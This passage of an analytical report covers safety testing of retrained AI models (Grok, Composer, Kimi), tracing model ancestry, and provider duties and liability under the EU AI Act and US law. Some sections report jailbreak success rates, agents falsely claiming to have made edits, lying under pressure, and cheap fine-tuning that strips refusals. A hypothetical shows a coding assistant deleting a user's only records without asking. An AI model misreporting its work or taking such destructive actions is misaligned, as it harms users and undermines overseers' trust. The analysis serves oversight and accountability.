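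Scores for other models in the same report show that a harness does not affect every model equally. On this test, three models scored lower in Cursor's harness than in their developers' own reports: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 2.0 points, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 by 6.4 and Kimi by 7.9. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5 scored 3.4 points higher in Cursor's harness and Kimi scored 3.5 points lower. The labs' own tests may have differed in other ways, but these results make it risky to assume that a harness has the same effect on refusals before and after retraining.

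### Grok 4.5's safety results

SpaceXAI published far more about the safety of Grok 4.5, its first joint model with Cursor. The model card is dated 14 July 2026, six days after the release. handyai noted in *Model Drop* that there was no card at launch. Early customers therefore had to choose the model without the card's results.

SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of requests it should have refused. The rate was 0.73% when testers used jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's refusals. The two tests used different requests, so comparing the rates does not show what effect the jailbreaks had.

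The model scored 20.4% on a test of bias, where lower is better. The test uses opposing versions of contentious questions to check whether the model favours one side, or gives an opinion where it should stay neutral. SpaceXAI calls this level of bias "contained", but gives no other model's score for comparison.

An average can hide large differences between languages. The general refusal test covered six languages, and a model that answered 0.2% of harmful requests in five of them and 5.6% in the sixth would also average 1.1%. Another AI model graded the answers, and grading errors matter when rates are this low. If the true rate were 0.5% and the grader wrongly marked 0.6% of refusals as compliance, the measured rate would be about 1.1%.

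The requests in these tests resembled those people send to a consumer chatbot, although SpaceXAI had not yet added Grok 4.5 to its consumer apps. The company says the results also apply to Grok Build, its coding tool. It does not say whether they apply to Cursor's harness, even though every Cursor customer could use the model.

A different test in the card is closer to a coding assistant's work, checking whether an agent claims to have made edits or run commands when it hasn't. Grok 4.5's claims were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8. In another test, which pressured Grok 4.5 to lie, it did so only 0.67% of the time. A developer who looked only at that result would overestimate the model's honesty in programming.

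None of these results shows what Cursor's data changed. Unless the card states otherwise, SpaceXAI tested the model after all its training. A better test would be to train two copies of the same base model in the same way, except that only one gets Cursor's data, and compare their refusals. This would be expensive at full size, but the partners could use a smaller model, as Cursor did with Qwen when it studied continued pretraining.

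An older Grok is a poor substitute for the copy without Cursor's data. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) also covers malicious use, but Grok 4.5 began a new family of models, so any difference between the two models could come from the new base model or other training.

### Corrections to the card

One change in SpaceXAI's 20 July revision of the Grok 4.5 card shows how much safeguards can affect a test result. The original card gave Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, because the model had refused to try. The revised card gives 78.1%, a figure from Anthropic's own tests without safeguards.

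The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. It changed Grok 4.5's score on DeepSearchQA, a test of research using web searches, from 85.3% to 38.4%. The new figures for Grok and Opus match their scores on an unrelated database test in the same card, so somebody probably copied the wrong numbers. SpaceXAI's next model card gives 85.3% again.

### Comparing Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives safety results for both models. In this table, all figures are percentages and lower is better.

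| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Harmful requests answered, standard jailbreaks | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Harmful requests answered, StrongREJECT jailbreak test | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Harmful or borderline hacking requests answered | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Self-harm conversations handled badly | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 0.67 | 1.90 |
| Bias | 20.4 | Not reported |

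SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 generally refuses more reliably than the older model in its tests of everyday and weapons-related requests. Refusal rates for dangerous biology and chemistry questions did rise to 100%, but Grok 4.6 did worse on StrongREJECT and on tests of self-harm and honesty.

SpaceXAI does not give the number of requests in these tests, so readers can't tell which differences are due to chance. By the formula above, a reliable test of the change from 1.10% to 0.93% would need about 55,000 requests for each model, while testing the fall from 0.73% to 0.04% would need only about 1,300. If the 0.04% is a simple share of attempts, the test must have included at least 2,200, so chance probably doesn't explain that improvement.

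However, the two models may have faced different jailbreaks. Grok 4.5's score is the same as in July, although SpaceXAI had described its collection of attacks as continuously updated. SpaceXAI may have reused the old score instead of retesting the model.

Even a fair comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of Cursor's data, because both models were trained on it and the rest of their training differed.

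SpaceXAI did use Cursor's harness to test Grok 4.6's programming ability. It could presumably have run the safety tests there too, which would have been useful because the model's safeguards vary between products. According to the card, only some of the places where customers can use it have extra filters for severe harms such as biological weapons. A customer therefore can't assume that a refusal rate from one product applies to another.

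### What the training summary discloses

SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is a standard EU disclosure form. Despite the title, its second version, from 12 August, covers Grok 4.6, which it describes as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5". The original training used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, as well as images, audio and video. The sources included public web pages, posts on X, licensed material and users' conversations with Grok.

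The summary mentions Cursor only in a sentence stating that the extra data for Grok 4.6 "included anonymized Cursor workflow data". It doesn't give the amount, the period covered or the kinds of work involved. The form gives the total only as "more than 10 trillion", its top size band, so Cursor's trillions of tokens for Grok 4.5 could be a large or small part of it.

The form also covers which AI models produced synthetic training data. SpaceXAI names its own Grok 4.3 and says it uses "other models" for subjects and tasks where data is scarce. It doesn't name those models or their makers, so readers can't tell whether Grok was trained on another lab's outputs.

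Cursor code had leaked into Grok 4.5's training data, and SpaceXAI developed Grok 4.6 from a saved copy of Grok 4.5. If that copy had already been trained on the code, removing the code from later data would not remove its effect on the weights. Grok 4.6's score of 69.9% on CursorBench may therefore be too high.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

A four-way comparison requires the tester to know which model the product started from. If the developer doesn't disclose this, the best evidence is usually the product's weights, which tend to resemble the original model's even after further training.

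The tester can measure the resemblance with cosine similarity, which SafeMERGE uses. For two unrelated lists of N random numbers, the similarity is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√N, or 0.001 for a part of the model with a million weights. A similarity of 0.05 would practically never occur by chance. Real weights aren't completely random, so a careful tester would also measure the similarity between models known to be unrelated.

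Missed matches are a bigger problem. Networks P and Q in the earlier merging example were identical except that their two hidden units were in a different order. Their input weights, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have a similarity of −1, which wrongly suggests that neither is a copy of the other. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder its units without changing its answers. The tester therefore has to match up the units first or measure something that doesn't depend on their order.

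An outsider without access to the weights has to rely on the model's outputs. One method measures how often two models' wrong answers match. Kim and colleagues found that the wrong answers of ordinary pairs of models matched about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, so a rate has to be well above that to be suspicious.

Suppose a product and a possible parent both answer the same 100 questions wrongly, and give the same wrong answer on 72 of them. If unrelated models agree on 60% of such questions, an unrelated pair would agree on 72 or more less than 1% of the time. But if the tester compares the product with 50 unrelated models, the chance of at least one false match is about 30%. The tester could reduce this risk by using more questions, or by using new questions to retest any models that matched.

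The way a model divides text into tokens can also help identify the model behind a product. Many APIs report the number of tokens in a request, and developers usually keep the original vocabulary when they train a model further. If a product's token counts for thousands of unusual words match Kimi's, it probably uses Kimi's vocabulary, but its weights might still be different because a lab can reuse a published vocabulary for a new model.

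An upstream lab can make detection easier by planting a fingerprint. Before releasing the weights, it trains the model to answer a secret prompt with a random code. An unrelated model would have about a 1 in 209 billion chance of guessing a code of eight random letters, so a correct answer is strong evidence of a connection. A wrong answer proves little, because further training may have erased the fingerprint.

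No single error rate applies to these methods, because heavy retraining makes a match easier to miss. False alarms also make up a larger share of the flagged models when few models have the ancestry in question. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 models were derived from Kimi, a test that catches 95% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of all others would flag 95 derived models and 99 unrelated ones. Just over half of the flagged models would then be false alarms.

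Distillation is harder to trace, because a student model may share neither weights nor vocabulary with its teacher. Rawat and colleagues' method also requires an earlier version of the student.

### Which tests need the upstream lab?

Anyone who can use a product can test how it responds to harmful requests, as far as its terms of service allow. Finding out why it behaves as it does often requires more access than a user has.

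| What the test would show | Who can run it | What the tester needs from the upstream lab |
|---|---|---|
| How often the finished product carries out harmful requests | Anyone with access to the product | Nothing |
| What retraining changed in an open-weight model, in the product's harness | The product developer | Nothing beyond the published weights |
| How the retrained model behaves in the original harness | The product developer, if it can obtain that harness | The harness and its settings, unless they are public |
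| What retraining changed in a closed model | Usually both companies together | Access to the original model, ideally without separate filters |
| What one partner's data changed in a joint model | Whoever holds the base weights and the data | Suitable saved copies of the model, or help with new training runs |

Cursor could run most of the four-way comparison for Composer 2 by itself, because it has both sets of weights and its own harness. Apple would need Google's help to measure Gemini's influence on Siri in the same way, unless Apple already has access to the relevant Gemini model. SpaceX owns both partners, so it should be able to run every test in the table for Grok.

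If a product calls an upstream model without changing its weights, the comparison needs only two tests, one in each harness. The upstream lab should keep the model fixed during both tests. Otherwise, the tester could mistake the effect of a model update for an effect of the harness.

### Independent tests

Outside organisations have tested Grok's abilities much more than its safety. SpaceXAI thanks 14 of them in the Grok 4.6 card, and most ran tests of programming, engineering or office work. It credits Scale AI with a test of radiological and nuclear requests, in which Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both scored 97.9% for correct refusals. SpaceXAI also gave unnamed outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without its usual restrictions, and says they confirmed the company's findings on the model's hacking ability. Readers can't check this without the evaluators' names or results.

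Other independent tests have covered upstream models. In November 2025 CAISI, a US government testing centre, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Composer 2 is based on a later Moonshot model, so CAISI's results are at best a guide to what to test in Composer 2.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the Moonshot model that Harvey used as its base. The audit covered honesty, refusals, jailbreaks and several other subjects in two set-ups. One used Moonshot's own service, with the model's reasoning and the provider's filter on. The other ran the published weights on another company's servers, with both off.

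This comparison comes closer to testing a combined system, because the model stays the same while its surroundings change. But the host, the reasoning setting and the filter all changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them caused a difference. The audit also didn't include Harvey's further training of its own version.

Outside testers also have little time before the next release. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that Grok 4.6 followed Grok 4.5 after 35 days, and Grok 4.7 came out about 40 days later. A six-week audit of either earlier model, begun at its release, would have ended after its successor was available.

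## Which company carries the regulatory duties?

When one company builds on another's model, a regulator that wants records, tests or incident reports has to know which company to ask. In the EU, the upstream lab is normally responsible for the model and the product developer for the product. But a product developer that retrains a model heavily enough takes on duties for the model too. Cursor appears to have retrained Composer 2 enough to meet the European Commission's threshold. American state laws use different thresholds and may assign the duties differently.

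### Who provides a model in the EU?

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose AI models on their providers. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Its provider is the company, European or not, that develops the model or has another company develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these definitions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

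As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Code counts as text, so a coding model can qualify. The Commission makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks.

If Cursor sends a request to one of OpenAI's models over a network, OpenAI is the provider of the model and Cursor is the provider of the system that uses it. A company that has another company develop a model and then markets it is the provider of that model. In the EU, Apple would therefore probably be the provider of its five models, however much Google contributed to them.

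A lab that supplies its model outside the EU can avoid being the provider by clearly ruling out use of the model in the EU. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider, even if it has done no training.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. One company can have several of these roles. Cursor, for example, retrained Kimi K2.5 and also built the result into its own product.

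### What the upstream lab must disclose

Article 53 of the Act lists the duties of every model provider. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators who ask for it
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
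- publish a summary of the training data

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the information product developers should receive, including the model's intended tasks, its design, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include safety test results, which Article 53 mentions only in the documentation for regulators. A product developer that wants to compare refusals before and after its own training may therefore have to negotiate for the upstream lab's results or run the tests itself.

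Labs that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties, as long as they publish the weights and information on the model's design and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. A company that builds on open weights can therefore be entitled to less documentation than one that builds on a closed model, even though it can change the model far more.

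Product developers can now complain if an upstream lab withholds required information. The European Commission opened its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) on 31 July. Complainants have to identify themselves, which may discourage a company that depends on the lab for its product.

### When retraining makes a company a provider

The Act does not specify how much a company must change another lab's model before it becomes a provider. The Commission's guidelines say it does so only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative test for this is:

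compute used for the modification / compute used for the original model > 1/3

For ordinary training, the test can be applied by comparing token counts, because compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, and the number of weights usually stays the same. If a model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company retraining it would need to use more than about 5 trillion of its own to meet the test. Training on one trillion tokens would be a large project for most companies, but would take only 7% as much compute as the original training.

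If a company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

Oddly, this fallback can give a company extra duties because the upstream lab kept its training compute secret. Suppose a lab used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model without systemic risk. A company that knows this figure becomes a provider if it uses more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model. If the lab keeps the figure secret and the company cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 90 times lower.

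A company that passes the test takes on limited duties. It has to document its own changes, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. It does not have to reconstruct the upstream lab's records. If the modified model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

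Responsibility for a modification below the threshold is less clear. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Act doesn't always specify whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply.

### Does Composer 2 pass the test?

Cursor's Lee Robinson seems to have meant that a quarter of Composer 2's total compute came from Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, which is nine times the one-third threshold. For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%, so the ratio is 85 to 15, or about 5.7, which is 17 times the threshold.

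Some of Cursor's compute may not count. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the model's attempts, and this compute arguably contributes only indirectly. But Composer 2 would fall to the threshold only if at most a ninth of Cursor's compute counted. This seems unlikely, because learning from an attempt normally takes about three times as many operations as generating it.

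According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor also used a low-precision 8-bit format for Composer 2's continued pretraining. Low-precision arithmetic is faster because each number takes up less memory, but precision doesn't affect the test, since the Commission counts every operation equally.

### Estimating the total compute

The total matters because the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common estimate is:

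compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Kimi K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, so the 32 billion figure gives a better estimate of its compute. Using the full count would make the estimate more than 30 times too high.

Moonshot has published the token counts. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report, describes joint training on 15 trillion tokens of text and images, followed by 500 billion and then 200 billion tokens of longer material. This makes 15.7 trillion:

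6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The report also says that Moonshot built the model on Kimi K2, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If the new training started from K2's finished weights, those tokens count too, and the total is 30.7 trillion. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives 15.5 trillion for the older model, which would raise the total by less than 2%.

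The table gives both versions. The rows for Cursor's models use the company's own statements about its share.

| | Counting only the newer training (FLOP) | Also counting Kimi K2's training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of Kimi K2.5 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's training for Composer 2 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2, total | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
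| Composer 2.5, total | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

On these figures, Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and both Composer models are above it. The Composer totals include Moonshot's compute because, under the guidelines, a company that starts from existing weights should count the compute used to train them. All the totals are well below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The estimate leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, the extra arithmetic for long passages, the training of the part that processes images, and any compute used to generate private training data. Including them could raise Kimi K2.5's figure, perhaps above 10²⁵. Composer 2's higher total would have to quadruple to reach California's threshold.

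Robinson's fraction is the weakest part of the calculation. Three times Moonshot's compute is equivalent to ordinary training on 47 to 92 trillion tokens, which is surprisingly large for a specialised coding model. He may have measured time on chips instead of arithmetic operations, or counted only part of Kimi's training. Such errors could put Composer 2 below the 10²⁵ line without changing the result of the one-third test. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and reducing the lower total for Composer 2 by 30% gives about 8 × 10²⁴.

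The provider of a model above the threshold can still argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category because it is less capable than the most advanced models. Cursor might point to Composer's narrow focus on code, but it could not rely on safeguards, because the Commission does not accept them as a reason to take a model out of the category.

This calculation is not an official finding, and no regulator appears to have published one on Composer 2. The European Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order its withdrawal from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the relevant providers of advanced models had signed the EU's code of practice before that date, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement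 powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

### Merging and distillation

The guidelines treat weights and outputs differently. A company that merges several models counts the compute used to train all of them towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If it merges two unrelated models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the merged model exceeds the threshold, although merging them took almost no compute.

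When a company distils a model, it doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the student takes 10²⁴, the company counts the student's 10²⁴ plus the compute used to generate any private training examples. If it had started from the teacher's weights, it would also have to count the teacher's 5 × 10²⁵.

The classification of Apple's models could therefore depend on the unidentified "common initial foundation". Google's compute counts towards the total if the foundation was a Gemini model, but not if Apple trained the foundation itself and used only Gemini's outputs.

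### High-risk systems under Article 25

Article 25 covers who answers for a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, and does not depend on compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

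A recruitment firm that sets up a general office assistant to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the model's weights. But Cursor could retrain a model extensively and still not come under Article 25, because a coding assistant is not normally high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. Amendments from 2026 require it to hand over enough technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give targeted access for testing. This is more than Article 53 guarantees. The original provider can avoid these duties if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

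The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model for it. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt from this rule. It is unclear how the rule will work when a lab publishes its weights for anyone to download and may not know who is using them.

The same amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed these rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as toys. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, says the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how companies in the supply chain divide responsibility.

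### How American states count compute

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer applies to an earlier model.

That wording is open to dispute when two companies train the same model. Suppose one lab uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another company adds 3 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold, but neither company has reached it alone. The statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has itself used or intends to use, so there is a good argument that neither company qualifies. Under the EU's test, the second company would become a provider, because it added 37.5% of the original compute.

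A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report includes the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. Developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, counting companies under the same ownership, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

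New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's computing cost more than $5 million, so a company could come under the bill with far less than 10²⁶ operations of its own. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, so a company that distils another lab's model should check the amended definition. It should also check whether Illinois's SB 315 would add the upstream lab's compute to the company's own.

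### How the roles shifted with Grok 4.5

Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, when Cursor and SpaceX were still separate companies. SpaceXAI published the model card and the EU training summary, which suggests it regarded itself as the provider. Under the guidelines, when several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the project, but this depends on the case.

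If Cursor worked on SpaceXAI's behalf, its training was part of the model's development and the one-third test did not apply. If it had independently modified a finished SpaceXAI model, the test would have depended on its share of the compute, which neither company has published. Cursor also offered Grok 4.5 in its own product, which probably made it the provider of that system and entitled it to documentation from SpaceXAI.

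The purchase in August put the model and the product under one owner. A company that builds its own model into its own product has both sets of duties. Further training by the same provider does not create a new model under the guidelines. SpaceXAI's training summary is consistent with this, since a single form covers Grok 4.5 and its fine-tuned successor, Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 has a new base model, so it probably counts as a new model with its own documentation.

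The purchase doesn't automatically merge the legal entities, so SpaceX's subsidiaries could still have different duties in the EU. In California, however, Cursor's revenue now counts together with SpaceX's towards the $500 million threshold. The purchase didn't affect the one-third test for Composer 2.5, because Moonshot remains a separate company.

### Is compute a good measure?

The main objection to using compute is that a change that takes little compute can make a model much more dangerous. For instance, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most of the refusals of one version of Llama 3. If each example had 1,000 tokens, the training used 100,000 tokens. Labs pretrain such models on trillions of tokens, so the fine-tuning took less than a ten-millionth of the original compute.

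Merging widens the gap further. Mixing a little of Gemma's base model back into its instruction-tuned version sharply lowered the ToxiGen safety score without any further training. A company that released such a merge would have used almost none of the compute that the one-third test measures.

A large amount of compute can also change a model less than expected. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored only slightly higher than the result Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5, even though Cursor apparently used several times the amount of compute that would make it a provider. Composer 2 improved much more on other tests, but the compute ratio alone would not show where the model had changed.

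The Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It uses compute because this single number reflects both model size and the amount of training data, and because companies can estimate it fairly easily. Companies can also estimate compute before training starts, whereas they can measure a change in refusals only afterwards. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own customer service would face a heavy burden if it had to prove that it had not changed the model's risks.

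The Commission says it chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would cover small changes to large models. But larger models are usually also trained on more data. An extra 400 billion tokens is 40% of the original training data for a model trained on 1 trillion tokens, but only 4% for one trained on 10 trillion. The same added data can therefore make a company the provider of a small model but not of a large one, even though the large one may pose the greater risk.

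The guidelines leave some room to correct for this, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model. In principle, the Commission could treat a company that used little compute to remove a model's safety training as a provider. However, its FAQ says companies become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark, so a company below it could reasonably believe that it had no duties as a model provider.

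The Commission expects few companies to meet the compute threshold at present. It says it may change its approach as the technology develops, and it is looking for other ways to judge capabilities. Testing which requests a model refuses before and after retraining would measure one important risk more directly, but regulators would have to agree on the requests, the test harness and how much change is acceptable. Regulators could keep the compute threshold for documentation and require a short safety comparison from any company that releases a modified version of an advanced model.

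## Who pays for harm, and what do contracts settle?

A regulator can fine a company for a harmful AI product, but the fine does not compensate the person harmed. That person has to claim under liability law from one or more of the companies behind the product. A company that pays can then try to recover some of the money from the others, and contracts between them often decide how they share the cost.

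### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, covers products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. EU countries apply it through their own laws. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

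Software counts as a product under the EU's Product Liability Directive, and the directive's introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*. A model inside a coding assistant is probably a component. The definition of a component covers intangible items, as well as digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, so it could include downloaded weights and a model that the product calls over a network.

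| Company | When it is liable | A defence that shifts responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the finished product | The product is defective, even if the fault lies in a component the maker chose to include | None based on another company's contribution to the harm |
| Maker of a component | The component is defective and makes the product defective | The defect came from the product's design or the product maker's instructions |
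| Company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, then supplies it | As if it had made the product itself | The defect is in a part that the modification did not affect |

A change counts as a substantial modification if product safety law treats it as one. Where that law sets no threshold, the directive has two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

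Compute is not a factor in this test. Fine-tuning on 100 examples could qualify if it removed a model's refusals, even though it would fall far below the one-third compute threshold that can make a company a model provider under the AI Act. But a lab that publishes weights normally expects other companies to retrain them, so one could argue that it foresaw the change. That argument would matter more to a company that fine-tunes a published model and passes it on than to Cursor, which is the manufacturer of its own coding assistant either way.

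When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as Moonshot and Cursor are, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU is liable too.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a merged model would probably be exempt. Moonshot probably could not use this exemption for Composer 2, because it described Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 as part of a commercial partnership.

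### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In the US, product liability comes mainly from state law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether a company can be liable for technology inside another company's chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024.

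Character's founders had developed chatbot models at Google before leaving in 2021. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google later supplied the chips and cloud services that powered it. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

On 21 May 2025 the court let most of the case go ahead, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and supplied infrastructure the app needed to run. *Is an AI chatbot a product*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that on those facts Google had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. The court dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI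 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

At this stage a US court must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would make liability plausible. One federal judge accepted the component argument as a basis for a lawsuit, so the ruling does not establish that Google supplied the model, that the app was defective or that the app caused the death. Other courts do not have to follow it. Character.AI told Futurism that the court was not ready to rule on all its arguments.

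The case ended before a trial could test the facts. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed to settle lawsuits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose any terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026), so they do not show whether Google paid anything.

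Google's alleged role also went well beyond publishing a model. A lab that releases its weights and has no further contact with the product developer could argue that it took no part in the integration, but this would be harder for a lab that trains a model jointly with the developer.

### One deletion under both systems

Suppose Ana keeps her family's history on a personal website. She asks a coding assistant to clear out unused files, and it deletes the database of family records and the only backup without asking her first. The assistant runs on an upstream lab's open-weight model, which usually asked for confirmation before deleting anything permanently. The product developer trained the model further to finish jobs quickly, which made it less likely to ask.

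In the EU, Ana would claim against the product developer as the manufacturer. She would have to prove the defect, her loss and the link between them, but not which company's training caused the problem. Under the directive, a court presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Deleting the only copies of someone's records during a tidy-up might qualify. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that she shows is likely.

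The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. If its logs show that Ana switched off the confirmation step and ignored a warning, the court may reduce her compensation because she was partly at fault. The developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, since researchers have reported since 2023 that further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

Ana can claim only because she is a private individual and the records were personal. The directive does not cover data used for professional purposes, and companies cannot claim under it for their own losses. Most of a coding assistant's business customers would therefore have to rely on their contracts or other national laws.

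Ana could also sue the upstream lab, but she would have to show that its model was defective. The lab would reply that the defect did not exist when it released the weights. That defence does not cover defects caused by software or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control, which includes modifications by another company that the manufacturer consented to. Courts may have to decide whether a licence that lets anyone modify the weights counts as consent.

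In the US, Ana would probably sue under her state's law. She would again need to prove a defect, a loss and a causal link, usually by showing that each was more likely than not. Many states restrict product liability claims for purely financial losses, and courts may disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. She might have to sue under her contract with the product developer instead, whose terms of service may limit what she can recover.

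To sue the upstream lab as well, on the theory accepted in *Garcia*, Ana would need to allege specific facts about its part in building the product. If her claim survived the first stage, she could demand internal documents from both companies.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What did Ana ask for, and what did she lose? | Her messages and any surviving copies of the records | Ana, and often the product developer |
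| What allowed the deletion? | The commands the harness ran, its permission settings and any warnings | The product developer |
| Which version of the model was running? | Version records and saved weights | The product developer or the company hosting the model |
| Did the new training encourage hasty deletion? | Training tasks, rewards and test results | The product developer |
| Did the original model have the same fault? | Tests of the original weights in the product's harness | Anyone with the weights and the harness can run them |
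| Did the upstream lab know about a weakness? | Internal tests and complaints from other developers | The upstream lab |

Version records matter most for products such as Composer, which can change several times a day.

In the EU, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a claimant who sues only the product developer will not get the upstream lab's internal tests unless the developer has copies.

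The comparison between the original and retrained models helps to divide responsibility between the companies. Suppose that, in the product's harness, the original model deletes files without asking in 1% of jobs like Ana's and the retrained model does so in 10%. If the retraining did not also prevent deletions that the original would have made, then:

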